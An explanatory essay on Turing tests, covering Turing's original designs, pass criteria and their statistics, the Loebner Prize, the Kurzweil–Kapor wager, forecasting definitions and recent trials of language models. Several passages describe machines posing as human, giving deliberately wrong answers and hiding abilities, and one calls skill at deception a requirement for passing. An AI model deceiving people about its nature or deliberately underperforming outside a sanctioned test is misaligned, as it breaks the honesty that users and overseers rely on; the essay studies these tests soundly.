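# Short conversational tests of human-level intelligence: time limits, expert judges and whether they can be gamed

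## Turing's game and the choices it leaves open

In a Turing test, a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the original in 1950 but left many of its rules unspecified, and people have argued ever since about what a pass would show. Much of the current debate is about short tests. Some people would call a machine human-level if it passed, say, a ten-minute text chat with expert judges. Others would accept only a much longer test run by experts, and still others deny that any conversation can define intelligence.

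### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a guessing game played only by people. A man and a woman sit apart from a judge, whom Turing called the interrogator. The judge knows them only as X and Y and must decide which is which by questioning them in typed messages, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the judge can't hear their voices. The man tries to make the judge guess wrong. If asked about his hair, for example, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the judge, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman does little good, because the man can type the same thing.

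Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as when the players were a man and a woman. A few readers have concluded that the machine must impersonate a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland argues against them in his introduction to the Oxford edition of Turing's paper, partly because Turing later gave the other part to a man. On the usual reading, the machine poses as a human and the other player is a human of either sex. Turing called the two players who answer the judge "witnesses", a term that covers both the human and the machine.

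Turing proposed this game as a replacement for the question "can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Answering that question by finding out how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think" would turn it into an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. In the game, an experimenter can count how often judges go wrong. The game also ignores physical appearance and ability. Turing saw no point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin, and no more reason to penalise it for losing a beauty contest than to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Judges can still type questions on almost any subject, and his own examples include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem.

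Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it fails the game, and he called this objection very strong. A man pretending to be a calculating machine would likewise give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing replied only that the objection does not matter if some machine does play the game well. Copeland infers that Turing meant success as a sufficient sign of thinking and drew no conclusion from failure, which makes the game a criterion for thinking rather than a definition of it.

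### Five minutes and 70 per cent

The figures that people most often attach to the test come from a prediction Turing made later in the paper, before answering his critics. He believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program a computer to play so well that an average judge with five minutes for questions would have no better than a "70 per cent chance of making the right identification". The machine he had in mind would store about a billion binary digits, some six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester computer of his day. He also predicted that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object.

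This is a forecast about computers around the year 2000. Turing called it a belief and went on to defend the use of conjecture in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that the length of the questioning and the percentage of correct identifications can be adjusted in the test, and that Turing fixed them only in his prediction. People have nevertheless treated his figures as a pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the University of Reading used them to announce that a chatbot had passed. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) calls this a misinterpretation.

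Letting a machine pass when judges are right 70 per cent of the time would also be lax, because such judges can still tell the machine from the human, if not reliably. Turing's own question, whether judges err as often with the machine as they do with the man and the woman, sets a harder standard. When Temtsin and colleagues ran the man-and-woman game at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 16 of 37 judges (43 per cent) picked out the man, which is statistically no different from guessing. The sample is small, but if the result is roughly right, a machine would have to reduce its judges' accuracy to roughly chance to meet Turing's standard.

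### The jury of 1952

In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, Turing described a different design. A jury, rather than a single judge, questions one hidden witness at a time over many rounds, and in some rounds the witness is a man. To pass, the machine must deceive a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Turing worried, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science records, that jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

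He also said that the jurors "should not be expert" about machines. That excludes specialists in how AI systems fail, whom many would now call in first, but not a chemist or a barrister. A report that Turing wrote in 1948 suggests a possible reason. He argued there that whether we see intelligence in something depends on "our own state of mind and training" as well as on the thing itself, and that someone who has worked out the rules of its behaviour may see none where another person sees plenty. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot concludes from this passage that Turing considered the judge's reaction part of what makes a machine intelligent. If she is right, a juror who already knows how the machine works is badly placed to have the reaction that counts. The exclusion is harder to justify if the test is seen as a way of gathering evidence.

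In the same broadcast, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with what Newman called "no questions barred". IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* uses the remark to reject the common story that he expected a machine to pass by about 2000. The two estimates are compatible if he expected machines to fool some judges for five minutes around the end of the century, and to withstand unrestricted questioning only much later. Or he may have grown more cautious in the two years between them.

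### What a tester has to decide

Neither version is complete enough to run. Turing never set a duration or said there had to be one, so a tester could let judges go on until they felt sure. He also did not say how many games to play. If judges cannot tell a machine from a human and are only guessing, they will still be right at least seven times in a trial of ten games about 17 per cent of the time. In a trial of a hundred games, the chance that they will be right at least seventy times is less than one in ten thousand. With only a handful of games, a tester can therefore barely distinguish a perfect imitator from a machine that judges catch 70 per cent of the time.

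The choice of judge is also open. Turing's forecast concerns an average judge, and his broadcast a jury without expertise in machines. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the judge's skill among the things that determine how significant a pass is, because skill affects how deep the questions go. "Expert judge" can mean someone who knows how AI systems fail or someone who knows the subject under discussion. An AI expert might probe for known weaknesses of language models, while a historian would ask about history and might never think to look for those weaknesses.

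A less obvious choice is what to tell the human witness. In Turing's game, the witness must help the judge. A witness who is bored, or who finds it funny to pose as a robot, gives the machine wins it did not earn. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that a tester can also make the machine's task easier or harder by choosing a witness of a different age or level of fluency.

Turing loosened the rules on what judges may ask over time. His first version of the game, in the 1948 report, allowed only chess. A weak player faced either another weak player or a "paper machine", a person working through a chess program by hand. Turing said he had tried something like it. The 1950 game allowed questions on almost any subject, but the judge could not demand a practical demonstration. In the 1952 broadcast, he said judges could ask "Anything", and their questions did not have to be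 real questions, any more than they are in a law court. In return, the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem human. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says his test excludes the riddles computer scientists use to unmask chatbots, such as asking who was defenceless when Booth shot Lincoln "because he was defenseless", but this is hard to reconcile with "Anything". A tester who sides with the broadcast can go further and run an adversarial test, telling judges to ask whatever is most likely to expose the machine.

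### One witness or two

The remaining choice is what counts as a pass, which depends on how many witnesses the judge faces. In the 1950 game, a three-party test, the judge talks to a human and a machine at once and says which is the human. In the 1952 game, a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human. Experimenters report a percentage for both designs, but 50 per cent means something different in each.

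In a three-party test exactly one of the witnesses is human, so a judge who guesses will be right half the time. Experimenters report the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. A win rate of 50 per cent means that judges cannot tell the two apart. Whether judges are trusting or suspicious makes no difference, since they have to choose one of the two. In these terms, Turing forecast a win rate of at least 30 per cent. A rate well above 50 per cent is peculiar because guessing would not produce it. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a rate of 73 per cent for the language model GPT-4.5 when its instructions gave it a humanlike character to play. The judges noticed some difference between the witnesses but took it as evidence that the machine was the human.

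A two-party test has no such built-in midpoint. The usual score is the share of conversations after which the judge says "human", which depends on how suspicious the judge is. A judge who suspects everyone will give both the machine and real people a score of zero. The machine's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of the human witnesses. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges called GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time and actual humans human 67 per cent of the time. GPT-4 scored above 50 per cent but 13 points below the human witnesses.

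Let *h* be the share of humans whom judges call human and *m* the share of machines that they call human. If half the witnesses are human, judges are right in (*h* + 1 − *m*)/2 of all conversations. With *h* at 0.67 and *m* at 0.54, that comes to 56.5 per cent. Accuracy falls to 50 per cent, the same as chance, when *m* equals *h*, whatever the value of *h*. This is the two-party equivalent of a 50 per cent win rate, and to reach it in this trial the machine would have had to be called human 67 per cent of the time.

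### ELIZA and the generous judge

Judges can be too generous as well as too suspicious. The standard example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist, largely by picking out key words and turning the user's statements into questions. It understood nothing, yet ordinary users could feel for quite some time that they were talking to something intelligent. The tendency to attribute a mind to a simple program is now called the ELIZA effect.

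A defender of the test can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that those people were not on their guard, whereas a judge in Turing's game knows that one of the witnesses is a machine and is trying to find it. The warning helps, but judges still called ELIZA human 22 per cent of the time in the two-party trial of 2024, and its win rate was 23 per cent in the three-party trial of 2025. Some of those verdicts may be careless guesses rather than the ELIZA effect. Even so, a program from the 1960s came within seven points of the level Turing forecast for 2000, which is another reason not to use his forecast as a pass mark.

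The number of witnesses also matters. In a two-party test, a judge who is quick to attribute a mind to the witness will raise the machine's score. Temtsin and colleagues favour the three-party design partly because it controls for this. The judge is equally generous to both witnesses but must still choose between them. Testers who use one witness at a time also need to test a weak program, such as ELIZA, and human witnesses to find out how generous their judges are.

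### Human, or as good as an expert

Proposals for a chat with expert judges often mix two different tests. In one, the expert decides whether the witness is human. In an early example from 1972, physicians read transcripts and found it difficult to tell whether they came from a patient or from Parry, a chatbot built to talk like a paranoid person. In the other test, the expert decides whether the answers are as good as an expert's, and may already know that they came from a machine.

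Turing's sample questions show that answering well and passing as human can require very different replies. When the judge asks for a sonnet, the witness declines and says it never could write poetry. When the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, the witness pauses for half a minute and answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Both replies help a machine pass as human, and Copeland notes that the rules permit a slow and plausibly incorrect answer. An expert marking for quality would give no credit for either. A machine that produced an accomplished sonnet in two seconds and added without error would do very well with that expert but lose the imitation game at once.

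Some evidence suggests that judges deciding whether they are talking to a human attend to things other than the quality of the answers. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an earlier public trial in which judges based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35 per cent) and on social and emotional traits (27 per cent). A physicist who cannot tell a machine from a colleague may therefore have learned more about its manner than about its grasp of physics. To test its physics, she could compare two unlabelled answers to the same problem, one from the machine and one from the colleague, and pick the better. The machine's answers would be picked 50 per cent of the time if they were as good as the colleague's, and imitating a human would not help its score.

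## The case that passing a short conversation shows human-level intelligence

We can't observe other people's thoughts, so we rely on what a stranger says and does to decide that she can think, usually within minutes. It would be unreasonable to demand more of her, and people who accept a short conversation as proof of human-level intelligence argue that a machine should not have to meet a higher standard. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) describes the intuition behind this view, that if a machine passed a real, full-scale test, refusing to call it intelligent would show "nothing but our orneriness".

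### Equal treatment

Turing made the argument in reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or a person thinks is to be that machine or person. Two people could then each believe that they think and the other does not. People adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks", Turing wrote, rather than argue about this forever.

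Politeness is a poor reason to believe that others think, so the argument needs another step. If behaviour is good enough evidence of thought in other people, it is good enough in a machine that behaves the same way, unless the two differ in a relevant way. Turing left it to critics to identify such a difference and did not prove that there is none. He expected most people who shared Jefferson's objection to drop it rather than doubt that anyone else thinks.

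Turing also pointed out that we already play a version of the game with people. In an oral examination, or viva voce, an examiner questions a candidate to find out whether she understands something or has merely learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined examining a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, would not mind the comparison, the machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. None of these replies is correct in the way that a sum is. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, published in The New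 Atlantis, credits Turing with seeing that responsive answers are a better sign of thought than correct ones.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin names a relevant difference in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. When we judge a person, he argues, part of our evidence is that we already know a human brain produced the answers. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that a piece of fruit was grown. If she learns that people have worked hard to make convincing imitations, a glance is no longer enough, and it is not prejudice to look harder. Maudlin denies that he is favouring humans or even life on Earth. He would trust a silicon-based alien more readily than a present-day computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved much as we did.

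Turing's example of the viva suggests that questioning can expose faked understanding. Examiners question candidates because good written work can be faked, and they reach a judgment without looking inside anyone's head. Maudlin would not accept this, because he thinks that no output, however good, can establish intelligence by itself. Even someone who sides with Turing should concede part of Maudlin's point. A few minutes are enough to judge a stranger because we already know so much about people, but we know much less about what usually accompanies fluent conversation in a machine. Equal treatment may therefore justify judging a machine by its answers, but not as quickly as we judge a person.

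### Why a pass is not a definition

Copeland reads Turing as treating success in the imitation game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. A definition requires both, so on this reading Turing was not defining thinking. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing said in a 1952 broadcast that he did not want to give a definition of thinking.

A thinking machine might still fail the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines one that refuses to lie on moral grounds. When the judge asks whether it is a machine, it says yes, so it loses every game, however intelligent it may be. The same entry answers the charge that the test is chauvinistic because it recognises only minds that can chat with us. The charge would be fair if Turing had defined intelligence as passing the test, but he claimed only that passing is enough to show intelligence, so something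 that cannot hold a conversation could still be intelligent.

Anyone who defines intelligence as passing the test has to say that the truthful machine is not intelligent and that a pass can never be mistaken. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues that such definitions are flawed because they stipulate that a measuring instrument is infallible. A doctor who treats a high thermometer reading as evidence of fever can find out that the thermometer is broken. If she had defined fever as a high reading, every high reading would be correct by definition.

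Shieber gives the example of monkeys at typewriters, who have a tiny chance of typing sensible replies to every question in a test. If passing were intelligence by definition, the monkeys would be intelligent on that occasion, and Shieber knows of nobody who has held such a view. It is more reasonable to claim that a pass is evidence of a general capacity to reply sensibly, whatever the judge might have asked. He says defenders of the test see intelligence as like fluency in Italian. If someone has talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to suggest that they are only pretending to be fluent. Critics see intelligence as more like a cold, which someone can fake by coughing because a cold has a hidden cause.

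Even for Italian, though, you have heard only a tiny fraction of what Pietro might say. Someone who relies on a conversation needs a reason to think that the judge's questions are representative of those she didn't ask.

### Dennett's quick probes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1985) argued in *Can Machines Think?* that a judge who can ask anything needs only a few questions, because a machine that could answer them would also have to be able to do an enormous number of other things. He illustrated this with a mock test for great cities. A city counts as great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat quenelles, a French fish dumpling, for lunch. Although these things aren't what makes a city great, a city that offers them all will almost certainly offer a great deal else, so the visitor doesn't need to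 check for the rest. Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, a short notice on an AI mailing list, recommended the comparison because it makes the role of the Turing test clear.

The viva about the sonnet is a good example of such a probe. In four short questions about one line of verse, the examiner tests the machine's grasp of metre, its knowledge of Dickens, its sense of what people associate with winter and its ability to tell that she is teasing. A programmer could have written the answers in advance only by knowing the questions, just as a small town could pass the city test by hiring an orchestra and renting a Rembrandt if it knew what the visitor would look for. This kind of preparation is so difficult because the judge can ask anything.

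How much a short test can show depends partly on how many questions the judge can ask. Suppose that a machine would give itself away on a share *f* of the questions a judge might ask. If the judge picks *n* of them at random and notices every slip, the machine passes with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At two questions a minute, a ten-minute test allows twenty. A machine that slips on one question in ten would pass about 12 per cent of the time, and one that slips on one in a hundred would pass about 82 per cent. To bring the second figure below 5 per cent, the judge would need about 300 questions, which would take two and a half hours. A skilled judge can do better by aiming at likely weaknesses and asking questions that call on several abilities at once.

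Dennett's argument thus depends on the judge, and it requires an unrestricted test, in which the judge may ask anything that one could ask a human being. He thought only this version was of "any theoretical interest at all". He warned that "cheapened versions" were everywhere and that people who relied on them would credit machines with too much understanding. According to Firschein's summary, he considered the full test "plenty strong if well used".

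Dennett also thought it very unlikely that any computer would ever pass, and complained that people "mis-imagine the test by orders of magnitude". This makes an actual pass harder to interpret than his argument suggests. The machine may have the vast range of abilities he thought it would need, or the judges may have used the test poorly, making it much easier than the one he had in mind. Deciding between these explanations requires reading the judges' questions as well as the score.

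### The Nature comment of 2026

The best-known recent argument from equal treatment is in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment that Nature published in February. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks wrote it with Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen, who works on both linguistics and computer science and is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones. Their answer to the title question is yes. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen told Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California San Diego.

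They use Turing's method. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they write that we infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, not by looking inside their heads. They add that "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates", and that the same applies to machines.

They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They take this to require both breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning doing well in those areas rather than engaging with them superficially. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think we can still recognise clear cases, such as that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

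Chen and colleagues devote much of their case to rejecting demands that they consider unfair. They argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, since experts make mistakes even in their own fields, or mastery of every cognitive task, which no individual has. Nor does a machine have to think the way humans do or surpass them. They also reject the demand for a body, noting that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds this hard to reconcile with their definition of general intelligence. If it means doing nearly everything that humans can do cognitively, and some of those tasks involve moving about in the world, he thinks it is odd to call critics biased for mentioning those tasks.

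The comment sorts the evidence into three levels of increasing difficulty. At the Turing-test level, a system shows basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results at international olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading language models of early 2026 had reached the first two levels. They did not require the superhuman level because hardly any human reaches it.

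Conversation is therefore the weakest evidence the comment uses. According to ZDNet Korea's summary, the comment holds that conversation alone would have satisfied most people ten years ago. It also argues that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models now provide, which could be taken as support for a short test. But the comment does not rest its own conclusion on such a test. Without the olympiad medals and the PhD-level problems, its evidence would show only that a machine converses adequately, which falls well short of the depth its definition requires.

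### Ten minutes of small talk

None of these arguments justifies choosing ten minutes. Turing's appeal to equal treatment sets no time limit, although he did want the machine's answers to be "satisfactory and sustained". Dennett's argument depends on searching questions, so time matters only because it limits how many the judge can ask. Chen and colleagues distrust exact thresholds altogether. Someone who proposes a ten-minute test has to add the assumption that judges will ask enough searching questions in that time. This could be true, since Turing's examiner would have needed only two or three minutes.

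Even if passing shows that a machine thinks, the proposal also needs a reason to conclude that the machine has human-level intelligence. Block notes that in discussions of the Turing test, "intelligence" means roughly the possession of thought or reason, not the quality that one person has more of than another. A ten-year-old has intelligence in this sense and can keep up a friendly chat. If passing a short test is to show that a machine matches an educated adult across many subjects, nearly all the evidence must come from Dennett's quick probes.

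A short conversation can't show human-level intelligence if the judge never tests for it. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows from Dennett's later writing a contrast between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". In Rapaport's version, the friendly judge is an ordinary person who can't tell the machine from a human or isn't interested in trying, and the probing judge is an AI expert who can. Dennett's argument covers only probing conversations. Almost any reply will do when someone asks how your weekend was, and a machine that has mastered such exchanges will get through any number of them. Judges in recent trials mostly made small talk, so they mainly learned that the machine was good at it.

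A defender can reply that passing even a short conversation is already a considerable achievement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, at the end of the twentieth century, the programs entered for the annual Loebner Prize could not carry on a decent conversation for even five minutes. The defender can add that a machine that passed could not have known what was coming, because the judges were free to ask anything. If it had been ready only for small talk, some judges would have caught it.

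That is probably right, but it may not show up in the score. Suppose one judge in five probes hard and always identifies the machine, while the other four just chat and pick it as the human 70 per cent of the time, perhaps because it is better company. The machine would then win 56 per cent of the time overall and pass, even though every judge who tested it seriously had identified it. A defender would have to report the probing judges' results separately to rule this out.

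Rapaport thinks that whether we take a machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is, so he would not count the friendly judges' verdicts as mistakes. On his view, a short and friendly chat is more important than Dennett allowed. But he considers a pass irrelevant to the social and moral issues that arise when people take a language model's output at face value. Such a test would not show whether a machine can be trusted with an adult's work.

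## The case for longer tests with expert judges

A friendly ten-minute chat may tell us little about a machine, but a longer, more demanding conversation may tell us more. People who take this view want to make Turing's game harder, with more time, judges who know what to look for, and human witnesses who have a reason to win. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that if people still could not tell a machine from a human after long, varied and complex exchanges, this would be robust evidence of human-level intelligence, at least for tasks that can be done through a computer.

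### Topics and minutes

The longest series of public tests was the Loebner Prize, a contest Hugh Loebner launched in 1990, which ran from 1991 to 2019. Each year the most human-like program won a bronze medal. A program could win a silver medal, worth $25,000, by fooling half the judges by text. *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges* (de Aenlle, 2001) reported that the gold medal, worth $100,000, required speech and vision as well. Nobody won silver or gold.

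The first organisers made the test easier. Shieber, who served as a referee, writes in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993) that they knew no program of 1991 could survive an unrestricted conversation and wanted to give the programs "a fighting chance". They therefore limited both the topic and the tenor of the questioning, and Shieber considered both limits "quite problematic". Each terminal had one subject, such as Burgundy wines or Shakespeare's plays, and a judge had fourteen minutes with it, according to the website Gigamonkeys. The limit on topics undermines Dennett's argument for quick probes, since someone who knows that every question will be about Burgundy can prepare for it.

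The organisers dropped the topic limit in 1995, but the time limit changed several times. In 2003, judges had five minutes with each of two humans and ten machines, according to ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test*. From 2004 to 2007, they had more than twenty minutes for each pair of one human and one program. This fell to five minutes in 2008 and 2009, then rose to twenty-five from 2010. But the BBC reported a limit of five minutes when it covered the 2015 contest.

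A longer test mainly lets the judge ask more questions. At two questions a minute, the machine that slips on one question in a hundred has an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten minutes without a slip. In twenty-five minutes split between two witnesses, it would face only twenty-five questions and have a 78 per cent chance. In two hours alone with the judge, it would face 240 questions, and its chance would fall to 9 per cent. A long conversation can also expose failings that a short one can't, such as contradicting something said an hour earlier or failing to use something the judge has just taught it.

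### Two hours with each witness

The best-known two-hour test is the subject of a bet. The inventor Ray Kurzweil says a computer will pass a Turing test by the end of 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor says none will. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three appoints the judges and the human witnesses. One member represents Kurzweil, one represents Kapor, and the third is meant to hold a middle position.

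In each trial, three judges question four witnesses, three humans and one computer, by instant message. Each judge spends two hours with each witness, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. Each judge then labels every witness human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer passes if at least two of the three judges label it human and its median rank is equal to or higher than that of at least two of the three humans.

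Kurzweil doesn't explain why he chose two hours in particular, but he says the committee's main aim should be to deter cheating. Several other rules fit that aim. The judges must not know the human witnesses personally or by reputation, because otherwise a judge could recognise the people and find the machine by elimination. The humans must not have used machine intelligence to enhance their own, so that the computer can't benefit from a comparison with people who are partly relying on computers. All four witnesses may invent their life histories, since a judge could otherwise expose the machine by asking where it went to school.

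A demanding test also gives both sides of a bet grounds for ignoring weak claims. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil was not satisfied, although a pass would have helped him win his bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot and predicted a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. The same article gives the stake as $20,000, which goes to charity.

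The forecasting site Metaculus uses two conversational tests in its definitions of general AI. The early wording of *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, which covers what Metaculus now calls "weakly general" AI, requires a machine to reliably pass a test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal. The test for "general" AI lasts two hours, and participants can exchange images and audio files as well as text. Judges are instructed to ask "interesting and difficult questions" that favour the humans. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a prediction market that copies the Metaculus criteria, adds that one well-designed demonstration is enough.

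Both definitions require more than conversation. A weakly general system must also score well on common-sense language puzzles and the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and learn to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A general system must also assemble a model car, answer expert questions in many fields and solve programming problems. A sceptic about conversational tests could take this as a concession that conversation is not enough, since even a two-hour interview is only one of four requirements.

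Forecasts of when these systems will arrive can change a lot in a few months. In March 2026, the median for general AI was September 2032, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. In a later 2026 list from Metaculus, it was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of forecasts between March 2028 and October 2036. The median for weakly general AI is 3 September 2027, with the middle half between September 2026 and November 2029. Each system must pass all its tests, so these dates are not forecasts of when a machine will pass the conversational test alone.

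### Who should ask the questions

The Loebner Prize competitions used different kinds of judges over the years. In 1991 the organisers recruited ten people through a newspaper advertisement and chose them partly because they had no special expertise in computer science. Later panels mixed specialists with lay people. The 2006 judges were a professor of cybernetics, a professor of artificial intelligence, a barrister and a journalist. The 2014 panel included two academics in computing and the television presenter James May.

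The Kurzweil–Kapor rules don't require judges to be experts. The committee appoints three judges using its "best judgment" and could choose people with no expertise in AI. In the two-hour test for general AI on Metaculus, judges are told to be difficult but don't have to know anything about AI.

A third Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), is much stricter. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours, and "informed" means that every judge and human witness has expert knowledge of current AI systems and how they fail. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to expose the machine and the human witnesses do their best to show that they are human. In an October 2025 copy of the page, the median forecast was 10 May 2029, though from only 175 forecasters.

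The argument for expert judges is that they can choose their questions. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a LessWrong post, stresses that the adversarial format makes the test much harder to pass, because a judge who finds one weak point can keep pressing on it. The post dates from the early months of GPT-4, and its claim that an unpractised judge can usually spot a bot in two minutes now looks wrong. Its point about weak spots may still hold. A judge who doesn't know where models tend to fail has to find a weak spot by luck, and even two hours may not be enough.

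The jury Turing proposed in 1952 excluded experts, but anyone who wants evidence of what the machine can do has good reason to prefer them, provided they find more faults than other people do.

### Whom the machine has to match

A stricter test also needs better human witnesses, because a machine can easily imitate someone who types "lol idk" for five minutes. This is presumably why Metaculus wants human witnesses who know how AI systems fail. Such witnesses can volunteer something a machine would struggle to produce, rather than wait for the judge to ask the right question.

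In other proposals, the machine must imitate unusually capable people. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, defined general AI for its own predictions as a system that passes an adversarial test against a human in the top 5 per cent who can consult experts on various topics. In 2003, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed a test in which the machine tries to pass for an expert in one field, such as chemistry. The judge would also need to know some chemistry, because confident nonsense might fool someone who doesn't.

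These versions reduce a machine's need to hide its superior abilities, which becomes a bigger problem as ordinary Turing tests get longer. A machine imitating an average adult has to hide them, as with the wrong sum in Turing's paper, and two hours of questions give it many chances to slip up. Steve Worswick, who created the chatbot Mitsuku and won the Loebner Prize five times, thought that even giving the exact population of Norway would make a chatbot seem less human. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* suggests that training could solve this problem fairly easily. A machine imitating a chemist has less to hide because a real chemist would also know the answers, although it would still need to avoid answering too fast or showing too much knowledge of other subjects.

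The machine must also lie to the judges. The Metaculus argument for a long test with informed judges, reprinted in Manifold's *AGI When?*, lists "a high level of skill at deception" among the things a machine would need, along with common sense, wide knowledge and reasoning as good as a human's. One trader commenting on that market thinks nobody will train a model to lie well enough, so Kurzweil could lose the bet even if machines became intelligent enough to win it. The trader may be too confident, since developers can give a model a persona without retraining it.

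### How many verdicts make a pass

Having too few judges is still a problem when interviews are longer. In the Loebner finals up to 2018, four judges each questioned every program once alongside a human, and a program had to fool at least two of them to win silver. Judges could only guess when facing a perfect imitator, so it would succeed 69 per cent of the time. A much worse program that each judge caught 70 per cent of the time would still succeed 35 per cent of the time.

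The Kurzweil–Kapor test has 24 hours of interviews but only three verdicts on the computer. Suppose the computer is a perfect imitator, so the judges rank the four witnesses at random, and each judge labels only the lowest-ranked witness a machine. Counting the possible rankings gives the computer a 9 in 16 (56 per cent) chance of meeting both conditions, so failing one trial would be weak evidence against it. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. If it had to pass all three, even a perfect imitator would succeed only 18 per cent of the time.

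The long, informed test has a much more generous pass mark. At least half the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20 per cent of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, the machine passes if at least half the judges guess that one of the people is the impostor. It would pass even if 45 per cent of the judges picked it out, although random guessing would pick it out only 17 per cent of the time. Someone who hears that a machine passed two hours of expert questioning would probably assume that the experts couldn't tell it from a person, but under this rule nearly half of them might have identified it correctly.

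### The same model under stricter rules

Rahimov and colleagues tested whether changing the rules changes the result. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and used the same language model throughout. In the simple version, a tester chatted for two minutes in one window, always with the model, and said whether the other party was human. In the enhanced version, the tester had five minutes and two windows, one connected to the model and one to a human.

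They added several other rules to make people take the task seriously. Participants had to pass a short quiz on their instructions, which covered only their own role to avoid confusion. The basic pay was 50 cents, and the tester and the human witness each received another 50 cents if the tester chose correctly, so both had a reason to help identify the machine.

The stricter, enhanced format made the model look considerably less human, with or without a persona prompt. Without the prompt, testers were right in 28 of 41 simple chats (68 per cent) and 27 of 29 enhanced ones (93 per cent). With it, they were right in 18 of 41 simple chats (44 per cent) and 22 of 31 enhanced ones (71 per cent).

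Rahimov and colleagues changed the time, the number of windows, the quiz and the pay together, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible. The two percentages also measure different things, because a tester in the simple version who suspected everyone would have been right every time. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was tiny even by 2025 standards, yet with its persona prompt it had a win rate of 29 per cent in the enhanced version, almost exactly what Turing forecast for 2000.

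The testers were not recruited as experts. Rahimov and colleagues reserve expert testers for a more ambitious "Ultimate Turing Test", in which the tester has experience of detecting language models and the human might be a software engineer. It would also cover images, speech and writing working code, so it would be more like a set of work trials than a conversation.

### The versions side by side

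The ten-minute chat with expert judges has no recognised author or written rules. The nearest precedent is probably the third Loebner contest, which Education Week (1993) described. Eight journalists, including the paper's editor, each had one ten-minute and one eight-minute conversation with every terminal. However, the topics were fixed, and the judges were not experts in AI or in those topics.

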